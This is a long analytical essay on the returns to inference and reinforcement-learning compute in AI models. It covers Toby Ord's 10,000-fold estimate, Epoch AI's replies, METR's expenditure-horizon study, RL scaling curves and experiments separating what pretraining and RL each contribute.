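Epoch AI replied to Ord the same month in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepting much of his case. It agrees that for problems a model can solve at all, spending on more inference often seems more efficient than spending on more RL. It also agrees that RL opens up new tasks largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which someone must pay for. It disputes his separate estimate of the returns to RL compute, and that the cost of inference lasts.

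Results on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, show how quickly the cost of reaching a given score can fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to think hard, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at its low setting with about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of the 5 to 10 times a year that Epoch AI "very roughly" estimates as the general trend. At the top of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

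The price falls because hardware gets cheaper, engineers find ways to produce each token with less computation, and models learn to reason more concisely, as Claude did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

Developers can also turn long reasoning into training data. A strong model works through many problems at length, and a program or another model discards the wrong solutions. The developer then fine-tunes a smaller model on the rest, and the smaller model learns to imitate reasoning it would have been unlikely to find by itself. If the developer keeps only the shortest correct solutions, the smaller model also learns to solve problems in fewer tokens.

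Suppose the strong model writes 10 million solutions of 30,000 tokens each, a total of 3 × 10^11 tokens. If the student model then saves 10,000 tokens on every answer, the savings match that total after 30 million answers, ignoring the fine-tuning and the difference in price between the two models. This moves some of the compute from each use to training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) also distinguishes inference that serves users from inference that a laboratory runs for training, and thinks the consequences for policy depend on which dominates.

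Epoch AI lists several limits to distillation. Below some size, a model is probably too small for general agentic work, however good its teacher. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark results may overstate the fall in cost. Long jobs are also hard to compress because a model can shorten its reasoning about a bug but still has to open the files, run the tests and read the results.

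Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions, since Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of ability and Ord tracks the price of whatever the best models can only just do. In AISI's fixed-budget trend, the length of the tasks models can complete grows nearly sixfold a year. If tokens grow in proportion to task length while the cost of a given task falls 5 to 10 times a year, a task at the limit of the best models' ability would cost between 0.6 and 1.2 times what it did a year earlier. These rates come from different kinds of task, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the cost of tasks at the frontier stays roughly level.

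### More tokens for AI, more time for people

Larger tasks take agents more compute, just as they take people more time, so higher spending on them doesn't by itself mean that an agent's abilities are illusory. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, makes this point in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Up to a certain task length, an agent's cost stays a roughly constant fraction of what a person would cost for the same work. Beyond that length, returns level off, and each further gain takes more and more compute. Redwood Research would reserve the term "inference scaling" for performance gains that come from raising spending closer to the human cost, or above it, which can happen only once.

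In a comment on the post, Ord replied that the early part of the curve looks even better than Redwood Research had assumed. He estimated by eye that some models' time horizons grew roughly as the fifth power of compute before returns diminished.

In another 2026 post, Ord asked whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person gains from ten times the time. AISI's cybersecurity figures give a rough answer. With twenty times the tokens, frontier models could do tasks about seven times as long, which implies about 4.5 times as long for ten times the tokens. A person with ten times the time can, by the definition of the scale, do tasks ten times as long. On this evidence, AI gains less from extra tokens than people gain from extra time, though it is far cheaper to begin with. AISI reported in March 2026 that a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always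 less than $60. Fourteen hours of a person's time at $150 an hour would cost $2,100.

In July 2026, METR compared agents with people in dollars. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. A person is the better value only above that budget.

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100 chips. Since 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR calculated that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let six models work on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each run over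 five days.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that survived a re-test. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Their horizons depend heavily on how hard one thinks the problem is for people:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon | Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
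| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

In most runs, 70 to 90% of the cost was chip time for the agents' experiments rather than for thinking, because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs and they used it freely. A more economical setup would have shifted the curves toward lower cost, but METR doubts that it would have raised the best speed the agents reached.

The newer models' gains kept growing with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars, while the human cost of each 1% gain had stayed about the same for more than a year. METR explains the difference with an apple-picking model, in which an agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement and finds little when run again after making those. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted about 70% of them. His favourite was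 a faster data loader, which GPT-5.5 wrote after studying the timings in its own training logs.

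## Does spending more compute on reinforcement learning keep paying?

A company pays for RL once but pays for longer answers each time someone uses the model, so a company with many users would rather improve its model through RL. How far it can do so depends on how quickly the gains shrink as the RL budget grows. In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that they shrink very quickly and that the period of gains that took little compute was nearly over.

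### Reading OpenAI's two charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts plotting the model's accuracy on AIME, the school mathematics contest, against compute on a logarithmic axis. The left-hand chart shows compute used for RL training, and the right-hand chart shows compute used to answer. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, though each seems to cover a hundredfold range. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version that Ord released a month later, reproduces a labelled copy from OpenAI that confirms this.

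The points in each chart lie close to a straight line. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. The 60-point gain that took 100 times the inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times the RL compute.

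Without rounding, the answer is 3.6 steps, or about 4,300 times. The difference from the rounded answer means little because the values were read from a chart by eye, but it shows how strongly the multiple depends on the slope.

Ord checked the slope in two ways. One check uses a chart from the o3 launch that covers four tenfold increases in OpenAI's RL training compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over that range, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the first reading. The other check uses OpenAI's comparison of the two finished models, in which o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore had the same effect as a roughly threefold increase in inference, which is again half as large on a logarithmic scale.

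Ord found the same threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5, but this adds little evidence because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute. He says only that he would expect this result if GPT-5 had used ten times as much as o3.

The evidence for the inference slope is broader than the evidence for the RL slope. Scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME problems and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, also rose from roughly 20% to 80% with about 100 times more inference, although other combinations of model and test flatten out earlier. Ord based the RL slope on curves from one company, OpenAI, on one contest. He reasons that other laboratories can't be doing much better because their models are about as good as OpenAI's.

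Ord compares RL with pretraining using two earlier estimates, one of them from programs that play board games. They suggest that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference. Each tenfold increase in inference corresponds to a hundredfold increase in RL compute, so a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute. This figure is much less certain than the 10,000, because it combines the uncertain slope with a conversion between training and inference from quite different systems.

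### Why the first gains were cheap

OpenAI could afford to multiply its RL compute by 10,000 because it started from almost nothing. Suppose that pretraining took 10^25 FLOP and that every tenfold increase in RL adds 15 points on AIME:

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Extra compute (FLOP) | Growth in total training compute | Extra FLOP per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 9 × 10^22 | 0.9% | 6 × 10^21 |
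| From 1% to 10% | 9 × 10^23 | 9% | 6 × 10^22 |
| From 10% to 100% | 9 × 10^24 | 82% | 6 × 10^23 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 9 × 10^25 | 450% | 6 × 10^24 |

Each row takes ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as the row above for the same 15-point gain. In the second row, that raises total training compute by 9%, once, for an improvement that would otherwise take three times as many tokens in every answer. This is well worth it for a widely used model. In the last row, the same gain takes five and a half times as much total training compute.

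xAI's chart for Grok 4 put RL level with pretraining in July 2025. Ord estimated that autumn that developers had already scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. For Grok 4, he calculates, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then using five years of the world's electricity to train the model. In the October essay he expected one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase. The November paper allows for "another jump or two", from an increase of 10 or 100 times.

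Some developers may have had more room to scale up RL than Grok 4's example suggests. On Nesov's guess about Anthropic's pretraining, RL on Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took no more than about 37% as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL compute would then multiply total training compute by at most about 3.4. Anthropic's progress in 2026 is therefore a poor test of Ord's forecast, because the company may still have been in the part of the table where scaling up RL adds less to total compute.

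The factor by which the cost per point rises between rows of the table does not depend on the slope that Ord read from OpenAI's charts. If RL added twice as many points at each step, a point in the last row would still cost ten times as much as one in the row above.

### How much can a model learn from a pass or a fail?

In an essay on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's site, Ord connects RL's shallow slope to his earlier argument about information. He compares about 3 bits for each pretraining token with at most one bit for each RL rollout.

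A token takes about 16 bits to specify at first, about 11 once a model has learned how common each token is, and about 3 when the model also uses the preceding text. Ord checks the 3-bit figure by dividing GPT-4's storage capacity by its number of training tokens. At about 30 bits for each of its 10^12 parameters, the model can store 3 × 10^13 bits, or 3 bits for each of its 10^13 training tokens.

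Ord estimates that on the longest tasks, RL provides roughly a million times less information than pretraining. He bases this on METR's tests, which let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task. Most of those were probably input, and Ord guesses that about a million were output.

A pass-or-fail rollout provides at most one bit, and less when the developer could have predicted the result. With a pass rate of p, it provides on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. The essay *bits per sample* extends this argument and assumes that going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes as much compute as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If so, a model that almost always fails a task at first spends most of its training on rollouts that teach it almost nothing.

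A group of attempts at one problem is useful for RL only if some pass and others fail. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) calculate the chance of this as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N for N attempts with a pass rate of p. With DeepSeek's 16 attempts and a pass rate of 1%, the chance is 15%, so the compute for the other 85% of groups is wasted. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance is under 2%, and they suggest that a stable update may need 10,000 attempts or more. They therefore fine-tune the model on several worked solutions to each hard problem until it succeeds at least 5% of the time, and only then start RL.

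One objection to this approach is that it counts bits but ignores what they are about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a writer who at first accepted Ord's reasoning, points out that RL can improve a model strongly in as few as ten steps. With R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, ten steps provide at most 5,120 bits, or 640 bytes. Pretraining on a single long novel provides far more, yet nobody expects that to transform a model.

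The essay's explanation is that most pretraining bits concern the exact wording of the text. Nearly all of that is noise to a developer who wants the model to fix a bug, while a reward for fixing the bug is entirely relevant. The best evidence it offers is a comparison between RL and fine-tuning the model to predict its own successful rollouts token by token. By a count of bits, fine-tuning should easily beat RL, but according to the essay it works less well. The essay gives no figures and describes itself as speculative, but this is the right comparison to make because the text stays the same and only the training objective changes.

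The objection is compatible with much of Ord's case, and he had already made a similar allowance. On both accounts, RL can improve a model in a narrow area but can't supply the broad knowledge it starts from, so the quality of the base model matters a great deal. Ord gives the example of an older DeepMind system that played Go better than any person but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child.

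A constant gap in information per FLOP would also not explain RL's shallower slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same amount, its line on a logarithmic chart would lie four powers of ten to the right but rise just as steeply. The line would be shallower only if the information gained per FLOP kept falling as training went on.

Longer rollouts could cause the shallow slope. DeepSeek's rollouts grew as R1-Zero trained. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the steps would then have half the slope, plotted against the logarithm of compute, that it would have with rollouts of constant length. It is not publicly known whether this happened with o1. If it did, part of the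 shallow slope was avoidable, since developers can limit the length of rollouts or train models to reason more briefly.

### A curve with a ceiling

Outside researchers can't rerun o1's training, but Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL gains grow on smaller models. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on these every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

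R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate on the held-back problems at that point. R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs around C_mid.

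For the study's largest run, A was 0.645, B was 1.70 and C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909 ÷ 50,000)^1.70 is 0.075, so the model should have made 1 ÷ 1.075, or 93%, of its possible gain. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the same calculation gives 98%. With a hypothetical starting pass rate of 0.20, the curve would predict 0.614 at 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.635 at 100,000, so the second 50,000 GPU-hours would add about two percentage points.

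Khatri and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continuing the run to 100,000. The later results closely matched the prediction. A power law, the kind of formula that works for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

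On this curve, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute depends heavily on the starting point. In the largest run, going from about 3,450 to 34,500 GPU-hours brings 75% of the total gain, and the next tenfold increase brings 12%. Ord also supposes that OpenAI's straight lines are the middle of a longer S-curve. If so, his figure of about 15 points per step applies to the middle, and returns near the top would be lower.

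The ceiling differs between methods. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer to reduce this mismatch raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, but also moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, so a short trial would have favoured the 14,000-token limit despite its lower ceiling. Repeated runs of one recipe differed by up to 0.015, and Khatri and colleagues ignore differences below 0.02.

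Other improvements mainly helped models approach the ceiling sooner. The effects also overlap. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time. Most versions still reached about the same ceiling.

The study also used a fixed set of 53,000 problems, so more compute meant more passes through the same problems. A model will eventually learn what it can from any fixed set. A frontier developer can buy or generate new and harder problems, and can move to a better base model. Llama 4 Scout, the larger model tested, had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. The curve therefore shows that gains from RL level off for one model and one set of tasks, but not that they level off in general.

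### Does the pattern hold for other models and tasks?

In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch to play two computer games, Starpilot, in which the player flies a spaceship, and Craftax, a survival game. Despite its general title, the study did not use language models. Its algorithm, A2C, trains a network both to choose actions and to estimate how good its position is.

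The trained players received Elo scores, as in chess, based on comparisons of two players' results on the same versions of a game. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. A player with that advantage wins about four times in five. Trends fitted to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP predicted results at ten times the compute to within about 6 percentage points of win rate. For the largest runs, at 10^19 FLOP, the predictions were about 11 points too high.

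This is weak evidence about how much a frontier model gains from more RL compute, because the networks were not pretrained and the largest runs used roughly a thousandth of the RL compute that R1-Zero probably took. But the choice of measure mattered, since the same players' raw game scores were much harder to predict than their Elo ratings. Benchmark percentages also have their own quirks as a measure, so Ord could have gotten a different number with a different test.

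Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law covers all RL. In the game Craftax, a smaller network briefly overtook a larger one as compute increased. They think the agents had found a more rewarding skill, reaching the dungeon, and were forgetting how to fight, so a large network had no advantage at that stage.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus some coding ones. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

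The two formulas were almost indistinguishable within the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that both formulas can approximate the same training process over a limited range, so a straight line over such a range is poor evidence that the trend will stay straight.

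RL can keep improving a model over a long training run. Microsoft AI (2026) describes designing RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model so that performance would keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute over many thousands of steps. Returns still diminish, because each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain.

### A law or an early recipe?

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI advised treating the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", citing the missing axis numbers, the small number of data points and the sensitivity of scaling trends to details outsiders can't see. OpenAI's labelled chart had already supplied the axis numbers, but the other two concerns still apply.

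Epoch AI's more important objection is that better methods can make the RL line steeper. In a chart by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL climbs more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently for o1 and o3, when it was a small part of training costs. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably made considerable progress since, mostly through better and more varied tasks, but it gives no measurements of this from a frontier laboratory.

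The 10,000 is very sensitive to such progress, because the slope enters the calculation as an exponent. If r is RL's slope divided by the inference slope, then matching 100 times more inference takes 100^(1/r) times more RL:

| RL's slope compared with inference's | RL increase that matches 100 times more inference | RL increase that matches 100 times more pretraining, on Ord's exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
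| Half | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Two-thirds | 1,000 times | About 32,000 times |
| Equal | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Doubling the slope of o1's recipe would take RL from the top row to the bottom one. Doubling is probably too generous a reading of the ScaleRL result, which comes from an 8-billion-parameter model tested on problems like those it trained on. GRPO also became unstable in the comparison after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit. When Chen and colleagues tried ScaleRL's recipe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it scored above GRPO on two of five tests and below it on three. Better methods may also steepen the inference line, in which case the ratio between the RL and inference slopes would change less.

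So the 10,000-fold figure is best treated as a measurement of OpenAI's recipe in 2024 and early 2025, on one mathematics contest. The evidence for diminishing returns in general is much stronger, because they appear in OpenAI's curves, in the open experiments on language models and in the game-playing agents. But these studies don't establish that returns must diminish at any particular rate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also finds that the score a model reaches with a given amount of RL depends strongly on its pretraining loss, which Ord's comparison leaves out.

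The exchange rate also assumes that a developer could get the same result from either RL or inference. Epoch AI points out that RL makes some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. The 10,000-fold comparison does not apply to those tasks.

Epoch AI believes that much of the work since o3 has gone into applying RL to new subjects instead of pushing mathematics and coding as far as possible. Early gains in a new subject take little compute, but the developer has to build tasks and graders for each one. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on mathematics can make a model worse at other things.

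## Can reinforcement learning's gains be separated from the pretrained model's?

The RL curves described so far each start from one base model. A better base model moves the whole curve, because RL can only reward behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. If attempts are made in groups of 16, the useful groups are those with both passes and failures. Raising the success rate from 1% to 5% increases their share from 15% to 56%, so the same number of rollouts produces almost four times as many useful groups. According to tmychow, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the whole reason for scaling models up was that smaller ones weren't smart enough for RL from human feedback.

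### One 50-point gain, two correct answers

Suppose a developer improves both its pretraining and its RL, then tests all four combinations. These scores are invented:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 20 | 45 |
| New base model | 30 | 70 |

The total gain is 50 points. If the developer upgrades the base model first, the upgrade adds 10 points and RL adds 40. If it applies RL first, RL adds 25 points and the base model upgrade adds 25. RL's share is therefore 80% or 50%, and both calculations are correct. They differ because 15 of the points appear only when both improvements are present.

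The finished model would lose 40 points without RL and 25 without the better base model. These losses add up to 130% of the gain, so they can't be used as shares of the credit. The Shapley method averages RL's contribution over the two orders in which the improvements could be added, which gives RL 32.5 points, or 65% of the gain. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but there are others, and no experiment could show that 65% is the right share.

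A claim that a stage caused a given percentage of progress is therefore incomplete without a starting point. A developer can test whether RL added 40 points to the new base model, but the claim that RL caused 80% of the gain depends on whether RL or the new base model is counted first, a choice the speaker may not have noticed making.

If the new base model with RL had scored 55 instead of 70, the two improvements would add up and the order wouldn't matter. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to real training for OpenAI's models, since the company never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, but several groups have tested this on models small enough to train many times.

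### Thirty-six runs on chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports the most thorough of these tests. It uses chess because a program can check every move and records of human games are plentiful. The researchers pretrained small language models on games from Lichess, a chess website, writing each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. They then fine-tuned the models on about 33,000 puzzles, with a chain of thought made of possible continuations of the game. Finally, they ran RL on about 62,000 puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

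They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP. For the RL experiments they chose models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each at several stages of pretraining, and ran 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL from each. That gave 36 combinations, to which they fitted this relation:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ 10^20 FLOP)

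The score is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that a model solves in one attempt. The term f is the score after 10^20 FLOP of RL, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The term g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Differences between base models remained after a lot of RL, and scores tracked pretraining loss more closely as RL compute increased. The rank correlation between the two had a strength of 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest.

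Models pretrained on more games also improved faster under RL. In refits that each left out one model size, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Over a thousandfold increase in RL compute, that comes to about 5 extra points. Like the 15 shared points in the invented example, these required both stages.

The straight line in this relation approximates the middle of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to show where their curves would level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. These models were all the same size, so even unlimited RL would not have made up for weak pretraining.

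The relation predicts well within the range of the data. When the researchers fitted it to 35 runs and predicted the remaining one, the typical error was 1.9 points. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, the error on those runs rose to 4.8 points, so the relation may be less accurate for larger models.

They also repeated part of the experiment in mathematics, using a 1-billion-parameter language model saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Longer pretraining again went with higher scores after RL and a steeper RL slope, but they couldn't test the effect of model size because they used only one size.

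### Dividing a fixed budget

The researchers used their relation to estimate the best way to divide a budget between pretraining and RL, trying about 400 splits at each of 260 budgets. The best share for RL rose from about 20% of FLOP at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was. In the actual runs of the smallest model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, starting RL early did not make up for a weaker base model, while at larger budgets further pretraining brought less improvement. A developer could miss the estimated optimum by several percentage points and lose almost nothing.

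This advice applies to a model that gets one attempt at each puzzle. The researchers also measured pass@16, the chance of at least one correct solution in 16 attempts. For the larger models, RL left pass@16 nearly unchanged or slightly lower, and extra pretraining often improved it more. A user who can check many answers would want a different split between pretraining and RL from one who needs the first answer to be right.

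The largest pretraining budget in the chess experiments was about 300,000 times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A chess puzzle also has one correct solution and needs no knowledge of the world, and the researchers warn against using their numbers as predictions for language models. If xAI's chart for Grok 4 compares FLOP, RL took about half of the total. That is outside the range the researchers fitted, so the chess results would not be evidence that xAI used too much compute for RL. The direction of the results is more likely to apply to language models than the percentages are, and it fits what developers did from 2024, when they began to raise RL from a very small share of large budgets.

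### Does a bigger base model make RL work better?

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of pretraining and RL by applying RL to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved during its pretraining on 50 billion tokens. For a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some repeat runs from such early copies did not improve.

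RL helped less on competition problems. Pretraining a model four times larger on the same text raised scores both before and after RL, but RL added no more than it had to the smaller model. Keeping the original size and mixing in 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, let RL add much more.

The larger network behaved like the case in the invented example where the fourth score is 55 and the order doesn't matter, while the extra mathematics behaved like the case where it is 70. The chess results point the same way, since the number of pretraining tokens affected the RL slope about twice as strongly as model size did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the larger network, though, because it had only 12.5 tokens of text per parameter, below the usual guideline of about 20. A fully trained one might have gained more from RL.

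In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) worked much closer to frontier scale, applying the same RL recipe to two mixture-of-experts base models, one with a trillion parameters (63 billion active) and one with 104 billion (7.4 billion active). The larger model reached 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 71.7% after 5,200. They conclude that larger models benefit disproportionately from RL.

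Those scores don't quite establish that, because they are final scores, which combine each base model's head start with what RL added. The larger model also uses 8.5 times as much compute per token, so if the rollouts were of similar length, its shorter run took about six times as many FLOP as the smaller model's. A developer deciding how to use a fixed amount of compute would want to see how the smaller model scores with six times as much RL.

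### New abilities or old ones?

If RL only brings out what a base model can already do, pretraining could be given the credit for RL's gains. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with large values of k to find out which problems a model could solve at all. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will usually fail it in an ordinary test, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

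The study tested open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL on mathematics, coding and problems with images. After RL, the models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

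Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems at least one solution had sound reasoning. Unlike the models trained with RL, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had.

Bansal and colleagues found that the narrowing depended on whether they fine-tuned the model on examples before applying RL. When they did, pass@32 fell during RL. When they applied RL directly to the base model, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. Prior fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still saw the narrowing.

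Difficulty explains more of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On problems that took 11 to 20 operations, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the RL problems were just beyond the pretraining range. Standard mathematics and coding tests are closer to the first case, since pretraining text covers them well.

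They also varied how often a particular kind of story appeared in pretraining, always in two-operation problems. When these stories made up none or 0.1% of the data, RL on harder problems of that kind failed. When they made up 1%, RL worked even on problems that took 20 operations. RL could combine simple skills into longer solutions, but only if the base model had already learned those skills.

They also found no single best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training, which is ordinary next-token training on data close to the RL tasks. With 20% of the compute on RL, models did best at pass@1 on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while with 80% they did better on the hardest problems.

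Totals such as pass@256 can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked each problem through RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell. In the chess models, RL on hard puzzles sometimes raised a correct move from under 5% probability into the model's top three, but on other hard puzzles it made a wrong move more likely.

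Researchers disagree about the order of these changes. In *Ring-Zero*, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing, which Tang and colleagues call discovery followed by sharpening. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the opposite order, with early training narrowing what a model can solve and longer training widening it. The methods and starting models differ, so both accounts could be right, but neither order is a safe assumption for a frontier model.

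Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's ability if the model would solve it given unlimited attempts. RL adds an ability only if it adds a problem to that set, and otherwise it improves efficiency. Taken literally, this definition leaves RL almost nothing to add, because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues make a similar point about random guessing, so they consider only practical numbers of attempts.

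With such a cutoff, the answer depends on the length of the task. If a job has 200 steps and all of them must go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% a step, it will finish 13% of the time, even though RL has taught it no new kind of step. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so the contrast is usually smaller. But much of the progress of 2024 to 2026 was on long tasks, where making a model more reliable is a very large contribution on its own.

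This is why settling the dispute, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls unresolved, would not show how much of the gains came from pretraining and how much from RL. Even if the base model could already produce every correct solution, users would not have seen most of them without RL.

### Why outside comparisons can't settle it

Researchers could isolate one stage in these studies because they controlled the others. Frontier models usually change in several ways between releases. A new model may have a different base, more RL, better RL tasks and a larger token allowance in tests. Three changes alone (base model, RL and test settings) give eight possible combinations of old and new, and outsiders typically have scores for only two of them, the old model and the new one.

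o3 scores about 18 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The published scores would be the same whether RL contributed 5 of those points and longer answers 13, or the reverse. The pretraining losses suggest that better prediction contributed little, but they don't separate the effects of RL and longer answers. More benchmarks wouldn't help much, since each would only add another pair of scores for the same two models.

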